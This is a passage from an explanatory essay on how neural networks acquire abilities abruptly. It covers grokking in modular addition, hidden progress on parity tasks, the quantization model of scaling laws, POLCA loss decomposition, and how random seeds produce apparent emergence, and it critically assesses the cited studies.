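2. It combines them with the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. Here that gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22. A similar identity gives a sine of 0.97. Those are the coordinates of 2, so the wrapping around needs no extra step.
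3. It scores every candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, where $w$ is the angle per unit. The score reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

On one circle, the neighbors of the correct answer score almost as well. The network therefore uses several circles at once, with a different angle per unit on each, and adds up the scores. Here are the scores for 5 + 4 with two circles:

| Candidate | 51.4° per unit | 102.9° per unit | Total |
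|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second circle raises the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With a modulus of 113, the best wrong answer on a single circle would score 0.998, so the extra circles matter much more. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five, which they call key frequencies.

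To check this account, they deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting everything else improved the loss by 70 percent. This is strong evidence that the finished network gets its answers almost entirely from the circles. The same procedure handles every pair, including the 70 percent outside the training set, but it only works modulo 113.

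### The algorithm grows before the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was already present earlier in training. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change more smoothly than the test score and lead up to the jump.

Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the output except the key frequencies and a constant. It falls when the circles can produce correct answers by themselves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing the key frequencies. Removing them has little effect on the loss while the network relies on memorized answers, but excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the circles.

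| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network built the algorithm over about 8,000 epochs (passes through the training set), but neither the training loss nor the test loss showed it. The sudden improvement came during cleanup, when the network shed its memorized answers. On an unseen pair, those answers only add noise to the algorithm's scores. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to related operations, grokking begins once the algorithm is strong enough to compete with that noise.

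The measures don't change entirely smoothly. The restricted loss bends when grokking begins, and the network's weights concentrate on the key frequencies rather sharply during cleanup. The measures also depend on hindsight, since nobody knew which five frequencies to track until the network had finished training. Nanda and colleagues say that they can't predict when the jump will come and that their measures are specific to small networks on this task.

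### Steady progress without memorization

A network can make hidden progress without memorizing anything. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parities, a task related to the bit task that Baherwani and colleagues used. The input is a row of random values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a few of them at fixed positions. In the main experiments every training example was new, so there was no gap in error between seen and unseen examples. The error still stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then dropped.

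In experiments by Barak and colleagues, the weights on the relevant positions grew gradually while the error was flat. The network did not seem to be trying combinations at random until it hit the right one. Random search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but they saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs with the same starting weights also finished at similar times even when they received different examples.

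For a simplified network they could prove that this happens. Suppose there are 30,000 inputs in three groups of 10,000, with one relevant input in each group. The network takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the three sums. All weights start at 1, and on average only those on the relevant inputs change. Each grows at a speed equal to the product of the other two, so if all three equal $w$,

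$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad w(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

The relevant inputs have to stand out against thousands of irrelevant ones, whose sum typically has a size of about 100. That gives these approximate error rates:

| Share of training time | Weight on each relevant input | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 50% |
| 97% | 33 | 49% |
| 99% | 100 | 34% |
| 99.5% | 200 | 7% |
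| 99.7% | 333 | 0.1% |

The weights grow tenfold before the error starts to change. Their growth is gradual in the sense that it is continuous, but it speeds up over time. Two of the network designs that Barak and colleagues tested learned parities without a plateau in the error, so the task alone doesn't determine whether one occurs. When the researchers instead trained networks on a small, reused set of examples, the networks memorized the examples first and then grokked.

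### Why memorized answers give way

A network that already answers every training example correctly doesn't obviously need a new method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay supplies the pressure. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights, which training adds to the ordinary loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

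$\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. Even with perfect training accuracy, a network can lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. If a general circuit is more efficient than a memorizing one, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the first and weakening the second. The jump comes late because the general circuit is slower to learn. In a simulation where both circuits were equally fast to learn, the delay disappeared.

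The general circuit's advantage depends on the amount of data, because each new example adds to what the network must memorize but requires no change in the algorithm. As a made-up illustration, suppose the algorithm needs 40 units of weight whatever the size of the training set, and memorizing needs 0.02 units per example. Memorizing 1,000 examples then takes 20 units, which is less than the algorithm needs, but memorizing 4,000 takes 80, which is more. The two need the same weight at 2,000 examples. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

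They predicted from this that grokking could run backwards. To test this, they took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and kept training them on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on unseen pairs collapsed to nearly zero, although the networks had received no new or conflicting examples. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. They also trained 200 networks on slightly more data than their estimate of the critical size, and at least six settled at middling accuracy, one at 83 percent. Their theory allowed this mixture of circuits but didn't require it.

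These results support the theory better than another fit to known curves would, because the theory came before the experiments. They also mean that a network can lose a general algorithm it has learned if its training data stop favoring that algorithm.

### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Power and colleagues' division network grokked without it, although on another task weight decay reduced the data needed by more than half compared with most alternatives. But Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularization. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a possible reason: rounding errors can stop unregularized networks from learning further. With a more stable formula for turning scores into probabilities, networks grokked on the usual tasks without regularization.

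Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found grokking with no weight decay while the total size of the weights increased. They explain it by a change in how the network learns. At first the weights $w$ stay close to their random starting values $w_0$, and the output is approximately

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

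In this "lazy" regime, the network reweights the features it started with and doesn't learn new ones. That can be enough to fit the training examples, but the network generalizes badly if those features don't suit the task. Later it learns better features, and its performance on unseen examples improves.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes in the weights can fit the data, so the network stays lazy for longer. As expected, larger constants lengthened the delay and small ones removed it. The same adjustment gradually eliminated grokking in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

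*When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking without weight decay and with growing weights, and presents this as contradicting Nanda and colleagues' cleanup phase. The result shows that grokking doesn't always require shrinking weights, but it doesn't rule out cleanup in the network Nanda and colleagues analyzed, where they measured it. Varma and colleagues had already conceded that their account was incomplete, and suspected that gradient descent has some other tendency that favors efficient circuits.

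The delay in grokking may have no single cause. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a simple model and finds that the delay depends jointly on the starting weights, the strength of the signal, regularization and the amount of data per input dimension, so similar curves can have different explanations. Model size also matters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) defines a "grokking point" as the smallest tested size at which all ten seeds show a delay.

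### A smooth measure and a new circuit

The disagreement about causes doesn't undermine Nanda and colleagues' main finding. Their network learned an algorithm that it didn't have at the start, and the algorithm developed continuously while the test score stayed flat.

This weakens Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's argument that a jump caused by a new circuit should appear under any reasonable metric. Someone who plotted only the restricted loss would see a fairly smooth decline and might wrongly conclude that nothing new had formed. The ordinary test loss does jump, so someone who plotted that instead would reach the right conclusion here. A smooth curve is evidence against an abrupt change in the quantity it measures, but it doesn't rule out a new circuit.

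In Windows on Theory, Barak treats the parity and grokking results as similar to Schaeffer and colleagues' smooth curves. The curves have similar shapes, but they support different conclusions. Edit distance rescores a model's answers and doesn't show how the model produced them, whereas restricted loss tracks a mechanism that the researchers had already identified.

Grokking is also an unusually simple kind of consolidation, because the network replaces a lookup table, which is useless on unseen pairs, with an algorithm that solves all of them. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation of the sharp transition depends on there being no solutions in between the two. Heuristics are intermediate solutions, because each one works on some unseen inputs. If a network moves from a lookup table to a few heuristics, then to better ones and finally to an algorithm, its score could rise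 in many small steps. Varma and colleagues expect realistic models to contain many kinds of circuit that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed.

### Models that see each text once

Another difference is that a language model sees most of its training text only about once, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network went through the same 3,800 or so sums thousands of times. Kumar and colleagues note that grokking is impossible with unlimited fresh data, because performance on training and test examples improves together. That improvement can still be sudden. When Nanda and colleagues provided enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply some way into training. In this respect, the parity experiments resemble pretraining more closely than grokking does, because they constantly supply new examples.

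Common phrases, facts and sums do recur many times in training data, though, so language models might still grok particular skills. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) makes an early case for this. Pretraining loss falls quickly, while the ability to copy from earlier text lags and then rises abruptly. But the paper's abstract doesn't describe copying as replacing memorized answers, so this looks more like induction heads forming than like grokking. One of the proposed parallels is also doubtful. The paper treats grokking speed as independent of dataset size, but Power and colleagues found that the delay grew rapidly as they removed data.

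In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied OLMoE, a much larger model with 7 billion parameters. Using ten copies saved during pretraining, they compared the model's loss on training texts with its scores in mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They counted a text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. Scores on related test questions rose later, at different times for different groups of questions, a pattern they call local grokking.

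They also looked inside OLMoE, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, the model's choices of experts for different texts in the group became more alike, except in the last layer. Test accuracy was higher when these choices were more alike, with correlations of −0.93 to −0.98 between accuracy and the distance between expert choices.

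This is suggestive but weak evidence of grokking:

- Low, stable loss doesn't establish memorization. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the loss on a text can settle before the model has trained on it, which is already a form of generalization.
- They grouped test questions by the point at which the model's answers became consistently correct. A group chosen in this way will show a jump at about that point whatever the cause.
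- Two quantities that both trend steadily over ten or fewer saved copies will often correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.
- They finetuned each copy lightly before testing it, so the results don't reflect pretraining alone.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise the last objection themselves and add that Li and colleagues had no proper set of unseen examples, so they created one. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on BLiMP's pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. From each pair they took the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

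They then compared when each group reached 80 percent accuracy in the 60-million-parameter model, using three seeds:

| Grammatical contrast | Delay for unexposed pairs, in steps |
|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set | 100–500 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | 0 |
| Subject and verb, first set | 300–500 |
| Subject and verb, second set | 300–900 |
| Irregular past participles | 500–600 |
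| "There is" constructions | 400–500 |

When the researchers instead divided the pairs at random, delays this long were rare on every set except the second. For most contrasts, a continuous score (the gap in log probability between the two sentences) generally rose over the same period as accuracy. Attention from the critical word to the word that determines its form also increased, mainly in a few heads.

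The design is better, but the delay may not come from memorization. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words than phrases that don't, and a model learns common words first. Dividing the pairs at random doesn't control for this, because it mixes common and rare words in both groups. Comparing exposed and unexposed phrases with equally common words would control for it. A phrase also counted as exposed if it first appeared late in the 2,000 steps, after the model had learned the contrast.

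Muckatira and colleagues were also highly selective. Only six of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs passed their filters, and one filter excluded sets where the unexposed pairs never reached 80 percent. They also dropped the set with no delay from their main analysis. They disclose these choices and how much shorter the delay is than in classical grokking. Their result is decent evidence that small models handle familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones of the same grammatical type. Neither they nor Li and colleagues identify an algorithm that replaced memorized answers, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

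## How many small jumps can add up to a smooth loss curve

Average loss falls smoothly as language models grow, but a smooth average can consist entirely of abrupt changes. A city's electricity use rises smoothly on a winter evening, although each lamp is either on or off. The smooth loss curve therefore doesn't show that models learn everything gradually, apart from rare events like the formation of induction heads.

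*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory of scaling laws on this possibility. The theory explains how language models could learn in jumps and still have a smooth loss curve, but it doesn't prove that they learn this way.

### A power law from separate skills

The theory makes three assumptions:

- Predicting text requires many separate skills, which Michaud and colleagues call quanta. A skill could be a fact or an algorithm, and a network either has it or doesn't.
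- Networks learn the most frequently used skills first. A larger network has all the skills of a smaller one, plus some rarer ones.
- The frequencies follow a power law. If $k$ is a skill's rank, the share of tokens that need it is $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant.

In the simplest version, each token depends on a single skill. The loss on that token is $b$ if the network lacks the skill and a lower number, $a$, if the network has it. A network with the first $n$ skills then has an average loss of

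$$L_n = a\sum_{k \le n} p_k + b\sum_{k>n} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k$$

The last sum is the share of tokens whose skill is still missing. An integral gives a good approximation:

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

The loss above the floor $a$ is therefore proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills $n$ grows in proportion to model size $N$, and this part of the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, which is the usual scaling law.

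An example with $\alpha = 1$, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ shows how the steps disappear. The most common skill covers 61 percent of tokens, and skill $k$ covers $61/k^2$ percent.

| Skills learned | Average loss | Drop from learning one more | Drop as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.152 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.0050 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.00006 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0000006 | 0.1% |

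When the network learns skill 101, the loss on the tokens that need it falls from 1 to 0, but the average loss falls by only 1 percent. After $n$ skills, learning one more removes a fraction of about $\alpha/n$ of the loss above the floor. For language models $\alpha$ would be around 0.08, so even the eleventh skill would remove less than 1 percent. Only the first few skills could be visible on the curve. This fits the small bump that appears when induction heads form, since they help predict repeated text, which is common enough to make them one of the early skills.

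The same reasoning gives a scaling law for data. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. Michaud and colleagues found the published exponents too messy to confirm or contradict this prediction. They also concede that their version treats network size and data as separate limits, whereas larger networks learn more efficiently from data in practice. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to motivate a formula in which the two limits act together.

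### Parity tasks with known skills

To check that real networks can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues combined 500 parity tasks into one dataset. Each input contained 100 random bits and a label that identified the task, and the answer depended on three of the bits. Task frequencies followed a power law. On each task, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The average loss over all tasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. Larger networks solved more of the tasks, roughly in order of frequency.

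Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much the averaging smooths the curve. With 64 parity tasks, the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single task.

These experiments show that jumps can add up to a power law, but they can't show that language works the same way, because the researchers built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data. Even in these experiments, some of the theory's predictions were wrong. The theory implies that a task ten times rarer should take ten times as long to learn, but in Michaud and colleagues' networks it took only about 6.5 times as long. As a result, the loss fell faster during training than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29.

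### Tokens that draw on several skills

Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but more typically it dropped at several.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" proposes that most tokens draw on more than one skill. It borrows terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several. For example, to continue the text "She was born in Warsaw, the capital of", a model might first learn that a place name is likely to follow, then that it should be a country, and finally that the country is Poland. If these three skills raised the probability of "Poland" from 0.001 to 0.01, then 0.1, then 0.9, the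 loss would fall from 6.9 to 4.6, then 2.3, then 0.1. These drops would look like steady progress if the loss were measured at only a few model sizes.

Minniti and colleagues produced a clean example of this. Each of their tasks combined two parities, one specific to the task and one shared with other tasks, and the answer was 0 only if both were 1. A network that has learned only how often each answer occurs has a loss of 0.81 bits (a bit is about 0.69 nats). Once it has learned the task's own parity, that parity determines the answer half the time and leaves both answers equally likely the other half, so the loss is 0.5 bits. On the task they highlight, the loss fell to about 0.5 bits, stayed there, and then fell again when the network learned the shared parity.

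For language, the explanation is almost too flexible, because if a sharp curve means one skill and a smooth curve means several, no curve could count against the theory. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. The sharp drops could also be noise, because the researchers had only one training run for each model size.

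Some of their measurements fit the simple version badly. In that version, every token has one of two losses, but the losses of the Pythia models did not form two groups. The loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083, so the theory predicts an exponent of about 0.077 for training steps, but they measured 0.037 to 0.06. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates this exponent rather than overestimates it.

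The power law doesn't help decide the question. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* explains that it can come from learning discrete skills one after another or from approximating a smooth function more and more closely.

### Splitting the loss by example and direction

If a token draws on several skills, its own loss curve can hide jumps in the same way as the average does. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to separate them. It splits the loss by token and also by direction of weight change. A direction here is a fixed combination of changes to all the network's weights, such as raising one weight by two units for every unit by which another falls. The method has four steps:

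1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already on the list. Afterwards, discard any direction along which the average loss did not fall over the whole run.
2. For each token $x$, estimate how much of the change in loss between two saved copies came from movement along each direction $b$:

$$\text{change}_b(x) \approx \langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle \times \langle b, \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t\rangle$$

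3. Add up these changes over time, which gives one curve for each token and direction.
4. Within each direction, drop the tokens whose loss rose and group the others by the shape of their curves.

The first factor in the formula is the slope of the token's loss along the direction, and the second is how far the weights moved along it. (The full method adds a small correction for curvature.)

Suppose a token's loss falls by 0.2 in each of four intervals, so its loss curve is a straight line. If the first two drops come from one direction and the last two from another, progress along the second direction began abruptly halfway through. POLCA can detect this abrupt start, which isn't visible in the token's loss curve.

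Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a small transformer that they trained to add three-digit numbers. They used 1,250 sums with four answer digits each, or 5,000 tokens. When they grouped the tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched digit positions (thousands, hundreds, tens and ones) but did not separate tokens that involved a carry from those that didn't. The highest share of carries in any group was 51 percent, close to the 45 to 50 percent or so expected in the tens and hundreds places with random digits. With POLCA, the highest share was 97 percent.

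This result is the best over all 50 directions, so POLCA had many more chances than the single grouping by ordinary loss. But that probably isn't the main reason for the difference. With the same directions but another measure, based on the squared slope of each token's loss, the best group was only 66 percent carries. POLCA's purest group is also incomplete, containing about 74 percent of the relevant carry tokens.

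They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group was "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". Along the same direction, the loss moved the opposite way on similar phrases with a different role, such as items in a list. Ordinary loss curves revealed only a simpler skill, completing nouns that consist of several tokens.

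The English results are harder to judge than the arithmetic ones. You can tell which digits involve a carry without looking at the network, so carrying is an independent check on the groups. For English, the researchers derived the descriptions from the groups. They looked for parts of speech that covered at least 70 percent of a group, then refined the description by hand after reading the ten most typical examples. A few parts of speech make up much of English text, so some groups may fit a simple description by chance.

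### How much depends on the chosen directions

Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated the arithmetic analysis with other sets of directions. They also counted the groups with a "hidden breakthrough", meaning one that came after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had leveled off.

| How they split the loss | Carries in the purest group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| No split (ordinary loss) | 51% | 0% |
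| By individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| Random directions | 90% | 3% |
| Directions of sharpest curvature, with the saved copies in random order | 86% | 30% |
| Directions of sharpest curvature (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

Random directions do nearly as well at finding carries, so the carry group is less likely to be a product of the chosen directions. The hidden breakthroughs depend much more on the chosen directions, since their share falls from 36 to 3 percent with random ones. This may be because random directions mix many skills together. It may also be because the researchers took about nine-tenths of the POLCA directions from copies of the model saved after step 1,000, which could make late changes easier to see.

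The definition of a breakthrough is also loose. The researchers marked the start of each curve's breakthrough at the step where its slope changed fastest. Even a gently bending curve has such a step, so the count shows when the largest bends occurred but not whether they were sharp. The plotted curves are better evidence of sharpness, and some do change suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the best choice of directions is an open question and that a single direction may combine several skills.

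### Finding skills without using their curves

A fairer test of the theory would identify the skills before looking at their learning curves. Otherwise the test may be circular, because tokens grouped by the shape of their curves will have similar curves.

In an early attempt, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on each token. They then grouped tokens with similar patterns, since the model probably uses some of the same machinery to predict them. Many of the groups made sense. One consisted of places where the model continued a numerical sequence, and the correct numbers varied.

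"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tests whether the sizes of the groups follow the predicted power law. The theory implied a slope of −1.08 and the measured slope was −1.24, which the paper considers within the margin of error. But the margin is wide. On the parity tasks, where the true slope was known to be −1.4, the same method gave −1.1. The gap between −1.08 and −1.24 also matters more than it seems to, because the scaling exponent is the size of the slope minus 1. Halving the loss above the floor takes thousands of times as many skills with an exponent of 0.08, but about 18 times as many with 0.24. The groups also come from a single finished model, so they can't show whether it learned the skills suddenly.

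In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead defined the skills in advance. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals or turning "run" into "running", and 38 that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested saved copies of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and noted when each model first passed 80 percent accuracy on each task. The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than its parts.

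That is decent evidence that skills build on one another in a fairly stable order. But in the other 22 cases, the model passed the threshold on the combined task before it passed on at least one part, and in three of those, before it passed on either part. Agreement between models also dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues set the threshold relative to each model's best score. The experiment provides little evidence about suddenness, because they used exact-match scoring and tested copies saved about 20 billion training tokens apart.

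The patching experiments by Baherwani and colleagues come closer to testing the theory properly, because they link a skill to particular attention patterns and don't rely only on the shape of a curve. But they cover only a handful of elementary skills, while the theory is about everything a language model learns.

### Discrete skills can be narrow

Even if the theory is right, a skill that appears all at once may still be narrow. Michaud and colleagues applied their grouping method to a small model trained on children's stories, and one of the "skills" they found was predicting "time" after "Once upon a". A network could learn that rule abruptly, but it applies to only one phrase.

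The carrying group is more interesting because it included carries into different digit positions. Those tokens would improve together if they relied on a shared carrying circuit, but they could also do so if several narrow rules, each for a different combination of digits, improved at the same time along one direction. The grouping doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The original theory does not allow for consolidation, because it assumes that a larger network keeps every skill a smaller one has and only adds more. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that scaling might change what networks learn instead of just adding to it. If so, the sum over missing skills would no longer describe how larger models differ from smaller ones.

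Experiments by Minniti and colleagues suggest that how often a network sees each task can determine whether it builds on earlier skills or takes shortcuts. They used pairs of parity tasks in which the answer to the simpler task was also a useful step toward the harder one. When the harder tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as the simpler ones, the network learned the simpler ones first, and its loss curves were consistent with it reusing them. When the same harder tasks appeared five times as often as the simpler ones, the network learned most of the harder ones first, and its loss curves were more consistent with separate shortcuts.

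## Why identical training setups succeed or fail by chance

Two networks of the same size can end up with different abilities even if they are trained on the same data with the same settings. The difference comes from the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data. Most plots of ability against model size show only one run per size, so a sharp rise between two sizes may partly be due to chance.

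### How luck produces a jump

In a made-up case, each run either learns a skill or scores zero. Larger models succeed more often and score higher when they do.

| Model size | Chance of success | Score of a successful run | Average over many runs | Most common result | A lucky sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 12% | 0% | 40% |
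| 4 | 45% | 60% | 27% | 0% | 60% |
| 5 | 70% | 75% | 53% | 75% | 75% |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model per size, and gets the most common result each time, sees nothing up to size 4 and then a jump to 75 percent at size 5. The jump appears only because the chance of success passes one half between those sizes. If the runs are independent, about 57 percent of sequences of one model per size contain a single clean jump of at least 40 points, and fewer than 1 percent look like the lucky one. In another 41 percent, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded.

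The average score rises gradually, but no network scores the average. At size 5, the average is 53 percent, but every run scores either 75 percent or zero.

In *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (later revised and retitled *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*), Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real networks by training hundreds of them at each size. One task was counting. Given 5 and 9, for example, a network had to output 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. They trained the networks on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. They plotted accuracy against size for each of 250 seeds. Accuracy jumped most sharply for seed 93 and rose most steadily for seed 205.

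Those two curves are the extremes of 250. Using the same seed number at different sizes also means little, because a bigger network needs a different set of starting weights. Each curve is in effect a series of separate draws, like the sequences in the table.

### Adding longer numbers than in training

The main experiment used addition, with 200 seeds per size. The networks wrote the answer's digits in reverse, so each carry went into the next digit they wrote. Every digit had a label for its position. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so a network whose rules depended on familiar lengths could fail.

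Zhao and colleagues varied the networks' size by adding attention heads to six-layer networks or layers to networks with eight heads per layer. At many sizes, the exact-match scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. As size increased, the most common score jumped from the low cluster to the high one, while the average rose more smoothly. When they counted every run above 20 percent as a success, both the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually.

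There was one exception. Between two and three layers, the results changed abruptly.

### When success becomes possible and when it becomes typical

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two sizes that readers couldn't tell apart on a plot with one run per size. Success first becomes possible at the smaller size, which they call the minimum capacity, and becomes more common than failure at the larger one. In the made-up table, these are sizes 2 and 5.

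On addition, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer. The scores did not drift upward together and then slowly split into two groups. To measure the change, Zhao and colleagues calculated how far they would have to move the scores at each size to match those at the largest size. That distance fell most sharply near the minimum capacity and was still shrinking gradually at the larger size where success became typical.

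Learning addition does require a minimum network size, but a single training run per size would usually misidentify that minimum. A researcher might conclude that a network needs a certain size to learn addition when many smaller networks could have learned it with a different random seed.

The threshold is consistent with Wei and colleagues' suggestion that a task with several sequential steps needs a minimum number of layers. On the counting task, one-layer networks of every width tested failed on sequences longer than those they had trained on, although they were nearly perfect on the training lengths. It's harder to tell how abrupt the threshold is, because layers can only be added one at a time and zero successes in 200 runs would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5 percent.

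### Why larger networks succeed more often

A wide network may have more chances to start well. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied this with sparse parities, the task in which the answer depends on a few unknown positions in a row of random values. Some neurons have starting weights that let them find those positions from fewer examples. If each neuron independently has a chance $q$ of being one of these, a layer with $r$ neurons contains at least one with probability

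$$1 - (1-q)^r$$

With $q = 0.001$, the formula gives 10 percent for 100 neurons, 63 percent for 1,000 and 95 percent for 3,000. The formula is a simplification, but experiments show a trend in the same direction. Edelman and colleagues trained 50 networks for each combination of width and dataset size and found that wider networks could succeed with less data.

They also prove a limit on luck. If there are $n$ positions and $k$ of them matter, then for at least one choice of those $k$ positions, the chance that training has picked up any information about the answer after $T$ steps is at most

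$$\frac{2rT}{\tau^2\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $r$ is now the number of parameters and $\tau$ is the amount of noise in the training signal. Doubling the parameters doubles this ceiling, and so does doubling the training steps. More data also raises it, by reducing the noise. The proof assumes the worst possible noise, so real networks may do better.

More width doesn't always help, though. On Zhao and colleagues' counting task, the average accuracy of four-layer networks first fell as width increased, then recovered. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded; accuracy among the successful runs, those above 50 percent, kept improving throughout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may explain reports of large language models that get worse with size and then better again. They don't explain why the chance of success fell. If wider networks benefit from having more neurons searching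 in parallel, it should have risen.

### Whether the clusters come from scoring

Exact match could create two clusters by itself, since it magnifies small differences in the probability of each digit. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the networks by their worst token:

$$\text{error} = \text{average over answers of } \max_i\,(-\ln p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the correct token at position $i$. Average loss would be a poor substitute because one bad digit barely affects it. If a network gives 39 digits a probability of 0.99 and the last one 0.01, its average loss is only 0.12, but its worst-token loss is 4.6.

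Under this continuous metric, the addition runs still formed two clusters at the sizes where exact match had shown them. The clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues used the lowest probability in each answer instead of the highest loss. This second check is useful because converting between probabilities and logarithms can stretch one part of a scale and squeeze another. On the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out. At the depth with the clearest split, about a quarter of the runs failed, and their losses formed a low, wide bump instead of a tight cluster.

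A histogram can also appear to have two peaks by chance. The dip test, another of their checks, measures how far a set of scores is from the closest distribution with only one peak. A large distance, or dip, is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test doesn't identify the cause of the peaks, so a large dip in exact-match scores could still be a product of the metric. Researchers therefore need to use the test together with a continuous score.

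### Relearning to answer MMLU

Training hundreds of language models from scratch would be very expensive, so for MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, Zhao and colleagues started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training on a mixture of news text and exam questions. They did this up to 80 times per setting, though some settings for the larger model have only 20 runs.

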